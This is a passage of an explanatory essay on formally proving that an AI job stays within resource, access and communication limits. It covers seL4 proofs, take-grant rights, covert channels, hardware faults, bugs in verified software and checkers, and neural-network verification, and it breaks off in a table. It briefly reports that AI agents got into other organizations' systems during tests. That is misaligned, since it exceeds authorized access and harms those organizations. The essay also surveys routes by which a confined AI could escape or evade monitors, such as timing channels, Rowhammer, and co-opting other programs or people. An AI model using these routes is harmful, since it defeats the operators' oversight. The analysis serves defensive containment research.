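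- A process starts a child with balance b. The kernel checks that the parent has at least b, then moves b from the parent to the child, so the total stays the same.
- A process ends. The kernel returns the unused balance to the parent or cancels it.

Neither event can raise the total, so the group never executes more than 10⁹ instructions, even if each child starts a thousand more. Linux keeps a separate count for each child, so a process could start a child just before its own time ran out, the child could do the same, and the chain could go on forever.

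Memory works in the same way. If each of the three children gets 16 MiB, the job keeps 16 MiB of its 64 MiB and can get the rest back when they finish. But the kernel also needs some memory for every process, for example to record where the process stopped when it last ran. If that memory comes from a shared pool, the job can use far more than 64 MiB by starting many tiny processes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that the seL4 kernel has no such pool, so a process that needs the kernel to store something must supply the memory from its own share. The version of seL4 that gives programs budgets of processor time can also count the time a server spends on a program's requests against that program's budget.

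Inheritance also makes the group easier to stop. In seL4, a manager that gave the job a block of memory can take back everything derived from that block. According to *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013), this destroys a whole subsystem in a single call to the kernel. The call takes longer for a larger group, and the kernel may interrupt it to handle other events, so the 100 ms deadline still needs a timing analysis. The memory limit helps because it also limits how many objects the kernel has to delete.

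### Access rights as tokens

A child should not have any access rights that its parent lacks. seL4 ensures this with capabilities, which are tokens that the kernel keeps in its own memory. Each one identifies an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and lists what the holder may do with it. A program refers to a capability by its position, such as "the fifth entry in my table". Murray and colleagues point out that a program therefore can't make up a capability. It can make up a position, but the kernel rejects any position that doesn't lead to a capability.

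When a program derives a new capability from one it holds, the new one carries the same rights or fewer. If R(p) is the set of rights that p holds, and a child gets all its rights from its parent, then

R(child) ⊆ R(parent).

By induction, no descendant holds a right that the job lacked. If the job has no capability for the network card, none of its descendants has one either.

Most operating systems instead keep a list of permitted users with each object. Heiser objects that a program can then get a privileged service to misuse the service's permissions. For example, suppose the job isn't allowed to change the system settings but a logging service is. The job requests that the service write a log to the settings file. The service is on the file's list, so the write succeeds. With capabilities, the job would have to hand over a capability for the settings file, which it doesn't have.

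### Can a right leak to the job?

Processes can also pass rights to processes they did not start. An unrelated program on machine A might therefore give the job a capability for the network card, and an operator needs to know whether this could ever happen.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied the question in 1976 by describing a system's access rights as a table with a row for each process, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Programs change the table through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can appear in a cell that did not have it.

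Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each process represents one square of the tape, and a right in the process's own cell represents the symbol on that square. The commands copy the machine's moves, and creating a process adds a square to the tape. A final command adds the right in question only if the machine has halted. A method that could always tell whether the right can leak would therefore solve the halting problem.

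Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question becomes decidable if no command can create anything, or if each command makes only one change to the table, though the answer may take a very long time to compute.

The take-grant model makes the question easy by fixing the commands in advance. A process with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. A process with a "grant" right over another can give it any of its own rights. Processes can also create new processes and give up rights. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that a procedure can decide, in time proportional to the size of the system's graph of rights, whether a right can leak.

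The procedure ignores the direction of the rights. Suppose the job has no rights over a logging program, but the logging program has a take right over the job and may use the network card. It looks as if rights can pass only from the job to the logging program. But they can also pass the other way:

1. The job creates a process V and holds take and grant rights over it.
2. The logging program takes the grant right over V from the job.
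3. The logging program grants V the right to use the network card.
4. The job takes that right from V.

A similar trick reverses a grant right. So one process can obtain a right from another exactly when a chain of take and grant rights connects them, whichever way each right points. A procedure can check this just by tracing these connections.

In the example, the logging program has to cooperate. Assuming that it will is reasonable if a capable system could trick the program or take it over, though an operator may think cooperation unlikely. The drawback is that the operator must treat two groups as one if even a single take or grant right connects them.

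### What researchers have proved about seL4

seL4's capabilities are a variant of the take-grant model. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, first tried twice to prove that the kernel follows the model exactly. Both attempts ran into trouble because one call to seL4 can correspond to several take-grant steps, and capabilities may move or disappear between those steps. They then tried comparing the kernel's behaviour with a fixed policy, and this worked.

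The policy is a graph. Its nodes are labels for the system's components, and its edges show which rights each component may have over the others. Write P for the policy, s for the state before a call to the kernel, and s′ for the state after it. Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about every call:

- **Integrity:** if the rights in s are within P, then everything that differs between s and s′ is something that P allows the running component to change.
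- **Authority confinement:** if the rights in s are within P, then the rights in s′ are within P.

The second theorem implies that each call leaves the system in a state where both theorems apply to the next call, so the two theorems together cover a run of any length.

The operator can give one label to all the memory the example job receives. Labels belong to memory addresses, so any process the job later builds in that memory has the same label. The theorems therefore cover descendants that don't exist yet, and nobody has to examine their code. If P contains no edge from the job's label to the network card, no descendant can change the card's state.

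The theorems require a policy under which the component in question does not have complete control over any other component. The policy must also give two components the same label if one can send capabilities to the other, which is as strict as the take-grant rule. Sewell and colleagues accept that this excludes some harmless systems, but say they have not yet needed a looser rule in practice.

Some components need more authority than the theorems allow. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks without letting information pass between them. The traffic goes through a copy of Linux, which, at millions of lines of code, is far too large to verify. Each time the terminal changes networks, a small manager deletes this copy and starts a fresh one connected to the other network. The theorems limit what Linux can do, but somebody has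 to verify the manager's code separately. The program that starts and stops the example job would also need separate verification.

Integrity prevents the job from changing another program's data, but the job could still signal to a program with network access, which could then act for it. Murray and colleagues addressed this problem with a theorem that compares two system states, as the Komodo proof does. If the states look the same to component p, to the scheduler and to every component that the policy allows to send information to p, then they still look the same to p after any number of steps. So if the policy doesn't allow information to flow from the job to p, nothing the job does can affect what p can observe.

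The proof revealed several unexpected ways to leak information. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. A program that deletes its own capability for an object could therefore find out whether another program still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by storing a spare copy of each shared capability where no program can reach it.

The information-flow theorem covers seL4's 8,830 lines of C code on 32-bit Arm processors, under these conditions:

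- the machine runs on a single processor core;
- programs take turns on a fixed schedule;
- the timer is the only device that can send interrupts, so programs have to keep checking their other devices;
- no device reads or writes memory without going through the processor.

The last condition matters for AI because a graphics processor normally reads and writes main memory directly, so the theorem does not cover a job that uses one. The proof also assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct. In 2013 it assumed a correct compiler as well, but according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proofs now extend to the compiled code on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

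Researchers have extended the security theorems to newer hardware. In 2021 the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel, announced proofs of integrity and confidentiality for RISC-V. In 2026 it reported in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* that the company Proofcraft had completed the same set for 64-bit Arm. For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, the foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what its specification describes. None of the proofs covers several cores running at once.

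The version with budgets of processor time would suit the instruction limit best, but its verification is further behind. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a proof of functional correctness for it on 64-bit RISC-V, with the Arm proof still in progress. The same release fixed a flaw that let some programs crash the kernel. Even certain verified Arm versions had this flaw, because the proofs assume that the operations that manage the processor's cache are correct. A later release fixed further flaws in unverified versions and in code that the proofs don't cover. The Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of them.

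### Work on other machines

Inheritance can extend to a second machine if both machines enforce it. Suppose the job on A wants B to do part of its work. The monitor on A subtracts 3 × 10⁸ from the job's balance and sends B a numbered message transferring that amount. The monitor on B adds the amount when it first receives the message and ignores any copies. The invariant now includes the budget in transit:

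instructions executed + balances on A and B + budget in transit ≤ 10⁹.

Losing the message on the network can only reduce the group's budget. A can use attestation to confirm that B is running the right monitor, and leases can stop the processes on both machines.

Now suppose that the job sends a 200-byte request to a cloud company's server, C, which executes 10¹² instructions to answer it. Sending the request takes the job perhaps a few thousand instructions. Every proof about A and B is still valid, but the computation as a whole has used a thousand times the budget. A theorem about A and B can describe what leaves those machines but not what C does with it, so the guarantee ends at the last machine that enforces the limits. This boundary has mattered in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their AI agents had got into other organizations' computer systems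 during tests.

**No outside connection.** The strictest remedy is to give the job no route to any machine except A and B. The proof is then fairly simple, because it only has to show that no process in the group ever holds a right to use an outside connection. The monitor still needs a separate link for stop signals and lease renewals, and the kernel must prevent the job from using it. This remedy suits a job like proving theorems much better than one like booking flights, which needs outside services.

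**A filter proved to follow its rule.** The operator can instead send all the job's traffic through a small program that passes only certain messages. This requires proofs that the job has no other way out and that the filter follows its rule. The kernel's theorems can supply the first proof. Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify small components on seL4 because the kernel enforces the boundaries between them. Most of these components have fewer than 500 lines of code.

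Appel and Felten give an example of such a rule, in which a program may send a network packet only if it is identical to one it has received. Their policy can also forbid sending the same packet twice. Under both rules, the job cannot compose a request of its own, but it can still choose the order of the packets. Twenty different packets have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so their order can carry 61 bits of information. The operator could prevent this by requiring packets to leave in the order they arrived, but the filter would then have to enforce that too.

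A more useful job needs a looser rule, such as permission to send search queries to one company. The filter can limit the number and length of the queries, but the proof does not cover what the company's servers do when they receive them. Another of Appel and Felten's policies requires a program to copy all its output to a log. The log lets the operator find out afterwards what the job requested, but doesn't stop the requests.

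**Enforcement on all powerful hardware.** Governments could require every powerful machine to enforce limits, instead of controlling what leaves A and B. Tegmark and Omohundro propose doing this with their chips that run only certified code. They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and releases it from drones. In their scheme, the data centre, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, so the attack could fail at any of these stages even if it got past another.

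This would protect people from many programs at once, including those whose owners take no precautions. It is also by far the most expensive remedy, because so many machines would need new hardware. It would not enforce the job's budget by itself. If a thousand machines each allow a program 10⁹ instructions, a job that can reach all of them can use 10¹² in total. The machines would also have to record which job their work was for and count it against a shared budget, as A and B do.

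### Covert channels

A job with no outside connection may still find a way to send messages. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data, and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data to its owner. Lampson listed ways that it might do so:

- It can write the data to a file that the owner later reads, or send the owner a message.
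- If the owner receives a bill for each use, the program can hide information in the amount.
- It can vary how heavily it uses the machine, while another program measures how much its own work slows down.

Lampson called the last of these a covert channel because nobody intended the machine's workload to carry information. He also gave a rule that resembles inheritance. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too.

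None of the four limits requires secrecy, but a covert channel can defeat the hardware and resource limits. Suppose the job on A can signal 100 bits a second through its use of the processor, and another program on A has network access and is watching for the signal. The job can pass that program its 200-byte request for work on C in 16 seconds. The second program has to cooperate, but a job that had found a weakness in another program might be able to make it do so.

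Murray and colleagues' theorem rules out leaks through anything that the kernel stores, such as memory and the registers in their machine model. It does not cover fine differences in timing, because the machine model doesn't describe them. Murray and colleagues think that nobody can fully remove timing channels from ordinary modern hardware, and that an operator can at best reduce how much information these channels carry. For instance, a program can start a call to the kernel just before its turn ends, which delays the next program slightly. The kernel could refuse calls near the end of a turn and empty the processor's caches between programs, but both measures slow the machine.

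Lampson suggested letting the customer decide what a channel carries, for example by fixing the bill in advance. Similarly, a filter could send exactly 1,000 bytes every hour, padding the message if the job has less to send, so that the size and timing of the messages reveal nothing. An operator who can afford it could also reserve A and B for the job, leaving no other program on either machine to receive a signal.

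### People and other AI systems

The job's results are useful only if somebody acts on them, and that action may start another computation. For example, an engineer might read the job's advice and rent a thousand servers. To prove that the limits cover those servers, someone would need to know what the engineer might do after reading each possible output, and which of the resulting computations count as started by the job.

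For a processor, the machine model lists the states that can follow each state, which answers the first question. No such list exists for a person. If the model allows the engineer to do anything after reading anything, no limit on what follows can be proved. A proof becomes possible if the model assumes that the engineer will never run code from the job without checking it, but the proof's guarantee no longer holds once someone breaks that rule.

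It is also hard to tell whether the job caused the engineer to rent the servers, because she may have planned to rent them anyway. In Murray and colleagues' model, a program's behaviour depends only on the registers and memory it can read, so they can ask what would have happened if the job had behaved differently. But nobody can put the engineer back into the same state and show her a different answer.

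Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic and claim people can model social systems precisely, as they do physical and digital ones. This is true of some rules, such as the voting rules in their meta-contracts, because a computer could check that a change received enough votes. But people can't use such rules to predict how others will vote, or to tell whether an AI system has persuaded them.

Another AI system is easier to model than a person in one respect, because a neural network's weights and program determine its possible outputs exactly. If the system runs on A or B, the operator can put it in the job's group, so its work counts towards the same budget. If it belongs to another company, the operator usually has neither its weights nor a description of its tools. Even with both, proving what it would do in response to every possible message would be far harder than proving anything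 about the job's memory. If the system passes its answer to a person, the same difficulty arises as with the engineer.

The operator can still limit the job's influence by restricting its possible outputs. If the job may answer only "yes" or "no", its users can decide in advance what to do in each case, and the job cannot add an argument or code. A 200-byte answer has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible values, too many for anyone to consider in advance.

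## What can go wrong between the proof and the physical machine?

A proof about a program is a statement about a machine model. For the example job it has the form

if the machine behaves as the model describes, then every run keeps to the four limits.

Nobody can prove the condition mathematically, because it concerns a manufactured object. Suppose a correct proof shows that a job never exceeds 10⁹ instructions, and the instruction meter stores the job's remaining fuel in a 64-bit register. If a cosmic ray flips one of the register's high bits and adds 2⁶² to the fuel, the meter will let the job run for about 146 years at a billion instructions a second.

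Random bit flips are one of several ways in which a real machine can depart from its model:

| What goes wrong | What the proof assumes | Possible effect on the job |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is incomplete | The formulas express what the operator wants | The job fills a disk that no limit mentions |
| Someone has doctored the compiler | The machine code does what the source code describes | A back door in the monitor lets the job switch it off |
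| The processor has a design flaw | Each instruction does what the manual describes | The job writes to the monitor's memory |
| Timing leaks information | Programs learn only what the kernel lets them read | The job learns the key that signs lease renewals |
| Memory cells disturb each other | A cell changes only when a program writes to it | The job alters the monitor's data by reading its own |
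| Someone tampers with the hardware | Nothing outside the model touches the machine | A thief extracts an attestation key |
| Radiation flips a bit | Stored values stay the same until a program changes them | The meter gives the job extra fuel |

In many memory chips, a program that repeatedly accesses the same rows of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, which may belong to another program. This attack, called Rowhammer, gets easier as manufacturers pack the cells closer together, and attackers have found ways around several of the defences.

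### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps data consistent across several computers, and two of them are designed to keep working when some of those computers crash. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, which the proofs covered. The bugs were in three other places:

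- 11 in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system;
- 3 in the verification tools;
- 2 in the specifications.

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. One server relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and crashed when a request arrived in two. Another system relied on a reliable network but used a message format that allows duplicates, so a repeated old message could overwrite newer data. One bug crashed code generated from a proved program. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server ran out of stack memory, a failure the proof did not cover.

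The specification of a system called IronFleet did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of its code so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this gap and had not meant the specification to cover it. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could make incorrect programs pass.

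Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study did not look for bugs in the operating systems or the hardware. But the pattern is encouraging for proof, because well-established systems without proofs had many protocol bugs. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three and no shim bugs. The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so people can test it thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

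Compilers show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compared the results from different compilers, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found some bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimization stages. They also found that CompCert's machine model left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the processor had only 16 bits for the number, enough for values down to −32,768. The assembler, a separate program, caught the mistake.

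AI agents have since written and proved a data-compression library called lean-zip. One of its main theorems states that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. By itself, this theorem would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged, so it doesn't show that the library makes anything smaller. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in April 2026 in which an AI agent ran the library about 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

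- The part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, crashed on a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, could write past the end of a block of memory. It added 24 to the requested size, and for a size near 2⁶⁴ the sum wrapped around to a small number.

The second bug is more serious because it affects programs whose own code is fully proved. A verified meter running on the same faulty runtime could have its counter overwritten.

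A careful project lists what it assumes without proof. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) assumes that the processor matches Arm's official description, and that the theorem prover and an unverified linker (the tool that joins compiled code to other software) work correctly. It also assumes that neighbouring parts of the operating system follow the agreed rules for exchanging data. The project has one proof about a driver and another about the compiler, but no single theorem connects them yet.

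### Doctored compilers and faulty checkers

Thompson's doctored compiler copies its backdoor into every new compiler it builds, and the backdoor appears in none of the source code. One defence is to prove facts about the machine code itself, as Necula and Lee did with packet filters. A doctored compiler could still produce bad code, but a sound checker would reject it. However, if the doctored compiler also built the checker, the checker might accept anything.

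David Wheeler proposed testing a compiler with a second, unrelated one. The second compiler compiles the first one's source code, and the resulting program then compiles the same source code. If neither compiler has been tampered with and both always give the same output for the same input, the final program should be identical to what the first compiler produces from its own source. A difference shows that something is wrong. The test can miss tampering that is present in both compilers.

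Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can undermine a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole string. The researchers evaluated the same expression both ways and so "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The false proof relied on an option that lets a proof use the results of compiled code. Lean lists this as an extra axiom, so a careful host could refuse any proof that needs it.

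In July 2026, researchers also found bugs in Lean's kernel, the program that makes the final check of a proof. On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, but only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which already gave the attacker simpler ways to cheat.

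A second bug, fixed six days later, could also be exploited against the tool that Lean recommends for checking suspicious proofs. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to exploit the bug in a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

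The host can also run a second checker that other people wrote. The Lean project reports that an outside checker called nanoda did not have the second kernel bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit that bug and a different one in nanoda, so both checkers would accept it. Nanoda's developers have fixed their bug too.

These cases are a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which people accept proofs from an AI they do not trust. They are also a reason to keep the checker very small. Lean's kernel handles a much richer logic than the 300-line Metamath checker, so there are more places where a mistake could go unnoticed. Tools that find proofs can have bugs too. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) found some in the program verifier VerCors by testing it with randomly generated inputs. A bug in such a tool is harmless if a sound checker examines its proofs, but VerCors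 users who accept its verdict directly have no such protection.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build two verified checkers for each format in which other solvers output their results. Disagreements between the two checkers revealed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But both checkers could share a mistake in the specification or in the code that reads the input. The guarantee depends on that input code, which no person had read.

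### The chance of a random failure

Omohundro accepted in 2013 that people can constrain purely digital systems precisely, but that for physical systems they can at best hope for a very low limit on the chance of a bad outcome.

A very low chance can still matter when there are many machines. Suppose a machine has a 10⁻⁹ chance of breaking a limit in any hour, and an operator runs 100,000 machines for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. The expected number of failures is

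10⁻⁹ × 100,000 × 10,000 = 1.

If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. How much this matters depends on the failure. A job that briefly uses too much memory may do no harm, while a single copy that escapes to an outside machine could make more copies of itself.

Redundancy can reduce the risk. Omohundro cites the Univac I, an early computer built from unreliable vacuum tubes, which ran every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. Suppose two machines run the same job, and a comparator stops both if they disagree. If each has an independent 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁸. If 100,000 such pairs each run for 10,000 hours, the expected number of double failures is 10⁻⁹.

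The comparator can also fail. The calculation also holds only if the two machines fail independently. Radiation is unlikely to flip the same bit in both at once, but two processors with the same design flaw will make the same mistake on the same input, and the comparator will detect no difference. Using different designs reduces this risk, although engineers who work from the same faulty specification may build the same mistake into both.

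Omohundro thought existing hardware was probably reliable enough for high confidence in the safety of purely computational systems. He expected that confidence to be harder to reach for systems that act in the physical world. He thought future machines that control the position of every atom might be easier to model because they would behave more like computer programs.

### Why an adversary changes the calculation

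Failure rates usually describe ordinary use. Suppose a processor gives a wrong answer only when it multiplies by one particular 64-bit number. A program that multiplies by random 64-bit numbers has about one chance in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of hitting it on each try, so nobody would notice the flaw in normal testing. A program that already contains the number can trigger the flaw on its first try, so a failure rate measured on other programs cannot help the operator predict what this one will do.

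Redundancy fails in the same way. If both machines have this processor and receive the same program, they produce the same error at the same time, so the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ no longer applies.

An adversary can also make hardware faults more likely. Bits rarely flip by accident, but a Rowhammer program makes them flip by repeatedly accessing certain memory cells. Omohundro warned that a system trying to break its constraints would push the hardware into conditions where the usual fault probabilities no longer hold. For example, the system might run a demanding calculation that heats one part of a chip.

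A useful guarantee would therefore have to cover the worst program as well as the average one:

for every program q that the machine might run, P(violation | q) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest chance of failure that the operator will accept. Proving this requires a physical model of everything that a program can do to the hardware by running on it. If people might attack the machine as well, the model also has to cover their tools.

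The ordinary calculation still works for some faults. A confined program cannot aim cosmic rays, so engineers can estimate how often the rays flip a bit. But the program can prepare to exploit a flip, so the estimate should count every flip that could help it, including those that would be harmless to an ordinary program.

### Sensors, erased keys and inspectable chips

Tegmark and Omohundro list several physical defences as challenges for researchers. One is a device with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A formal rule would determine when the device warns other machines and when it erases its secrets. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, which would require a complete list of those attacks. A sensor helps only if the attack changes something it measures. The interposers used against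 Intel and AMD processors sat outside the chip, so sensors inside it might not have detected them.

An attacker may also fool a sensor, for example by replacing a camera's video. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, which makes this harder. But if all the sensors send their readings through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer can alter the readings so that they still agree. Researchers would need a way to calculate how reliable the combined readings are when someone is trying to falsify them.

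Erasing keys on intrusion protects a program only if the device notices the intrusion in time and still has enough power to erase them. It doesn't help if the attacker has already copied a key. If the device is too sensitive, a harmless bump can make it erase its keys and stop working. For dangerous chemicals or biological samples, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a physical equivalent that destroys the material when someone breaks in. A false alarm would then do even more damage.

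Chips could also be designed so that sensors reveal every alteration made during manufacture, but nobody has shown how to guarantee this. Such a design would expose an attack that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, in which someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip as it is made. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, and when it is full, it opens a back door. Ordinary testing is unlikely to use the instruction often enough to trigger this.

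If the only thorough inspection destroys the chip, the buyer can inspect only a sample. Suppose one chip in a batch of 100,000 contains the capacitor. Inspecting 1,000 chips chosen at random leaves a 99% chance of missing it. Sampling is better at detecting a change the manufacturer made to the whole design than a change somebody made to a particular chip.

The last defence is a network of machines in which the others keep the limits in force if an attacker takes over one. The mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts in the 1950s, but he assumed that the parts failed at random. Tegmark and Omohundro want a similar theory for parts that an adversary chooses to attack, with a proof of how many parts can fail before the whole network fails.

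### A bet on an unpickable lock

A mechanical lock would be a modest test of these ideas. In 2024, Omohundro and the AI safety researcher Ben Goldhaber included a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" in a list of useful projects. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who supports research on formal verification but doubts that it can guarantee safety in such broad settings, offered to bet that the lock project would fail or that nobody would attempt it. He was willing to stake up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Goldhaber accepted the bet on these terms:

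- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified design, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and made at least three working copies.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are secure against picking, and people trying to pick the lock must be able to study the design beforehand.
- If such a lock exists, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
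- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or if nobody credible tries to pick it, each gives half of his stake to charity.

Much of the difficulty is in defining "pick". One commenter asked whether it would include a key-shaped electronic device that senses the pins and adjusts its shape. Omohundro replied that a security proof always applies to a stated class of attackers. He suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that decides whether it is correct, so that nothing an attacker can reach contains information about the right key. This design could defeat the electronic key, but it would not stop someone drilling through the door, which the bet does not count as picking.

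Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%, although he did not concede. He had expected at least one relevant project to begin within six months, and none had. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a verified lock or a settled bet, so Hatfield-Dodds was likely to win. A win for him would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, because apparently nobody has made a serious attempt. It would be stronger evidence against expecting physical guarantees soon, since a lock is far simpler than a data centre and its designers would not have to model a program searching for a way to escape.

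## Can such proofs be produced for today's AI systems?

A proof of the four limits mostly concerns ordinary software. A neural network's weights do nothing until a program loads them, combines them with an input and passes on the result. The limits restrict that program and the kernel and hardware under it, so the operator needs a theorem of the form

for every set of weights w and every input x, every run of the program on w and x keeps to the four limits.

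The proof treats the weights as arbitrary data, so a larger or more capable network doesn't make it harder. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs a memory limit above 140 GB instead of 64 MiB, but the formula is otherwise the same. Existing methods could probably verify such a container for a network that runs on an ordinary processor. But seL4's information-flow theorem doesn't cover graphics processors, because it excludes devices that access memory directly.

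However, the theorem also holds for dangerous weights, so a network inside a fully proved container can still hide back doors in the code it writes for people.

### Proofs about the network itself

Ruling out such behaviour takes a theorem about particular weights. The simplest method calculates a range for each number in the network, starting from the ranges of the inputs. The calculated range always contains every value the number can take, so if the final range excludes the bad outputs, the proof is complete. But a range doesn't record how one number depends on another. If x lies in [0, 1], the rule for subtraction gives

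x − x ∈ [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1],

although x − x is always 0.

In a deep network, this error can grow with every layer. Suppose a layer turns two numbers, u and v, into (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Applying this layer twice returns the original u and v. But if u and v start with ranges of width 1, the calculated ranges have width √2 after one layer and 2 after two. After 100 layers, the true width is still 1, but the calculated width is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which is too loose to prove anything useful. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, which trims some ranges but doesn't restore the lost information.

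More precise methods track the dependencies but need much more computing time. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues studied networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. They showed that deciding exactly whether such a network has a given property is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Their solver, Reluplex, handled drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Large language models have millions of comparable units.

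People could also write down specifications for the collision-avoidance networks, such as what to advise when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Nobody knows how to turn a requirement for a language model, such as "helps nobody build a weapon", into a formula about sequences of tokens, as a proof would require.

A narrower kind of proof already works on large networks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves cryptographically that a specific model generated a specific reply. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing it has an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary serving. An operator could use such proofs to detect whether someone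 has replaced the approved weights, which would help with the self-improvement limit. The proofs don't show how the model would reply to any other prompt.

### Two ways around the network

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the network with verified code that does the same task. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried this on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their method trained a small network on each task, simplified it and translated it into Python. It succeeded on 32. But the tasks all have short programs, and there may be no short program for recognizing a face or judging an essay.

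AI models have since become much better at writing code, so a designer can often ask a model for the program and skip the extraction. This works for tasks that ordinary code can do. For other tasks, the network stays in the finished system.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Omohundro, Tegmark, Barrett and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their approach has three parts:

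- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof can concern a plan that the network produces, so nobody has to analyse the network. For example, suppose an AI system controls a valve on a chemical tank, and the specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. According to the world model, the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a minute while the valve is closed. The pressure is now 5 bar, and the system proposes closing the valve for 20 minutes. The verifier calculates

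5 + 20 × 0.2 = 9 bar

and accepts the plan. It would do the same if the plan came from a person or a random number generator. But if a blocked pipe makes the real pressure rise by 0.3 bar a minute, it reaches 11 bar despite the valid proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require certainty. The verifier can prove an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the world model can include uncertainty about its own contents. They describe a range of options for each part, and the strongest option for the world model is one derived soundly from the laws of physics.

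Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people write world models and specifications and then check other AI systems against them. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to fund a new organization for the machine-learning part of the work and began putting more emphasis on mathematical tools that other AI models could use. It published a new thesis for the programme in May 2026 and has called for proposals on cybersecurity, where the world model can often be a model of a computer.

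### The falling cost of proofs

For decades, few people could afford to verify a large program. The developers of seL4 needed about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. AI has reduced the human effort sharply, as these projects show:

| Project | Who wrote the proofs | Lines of proof | Human effort or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler | People | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
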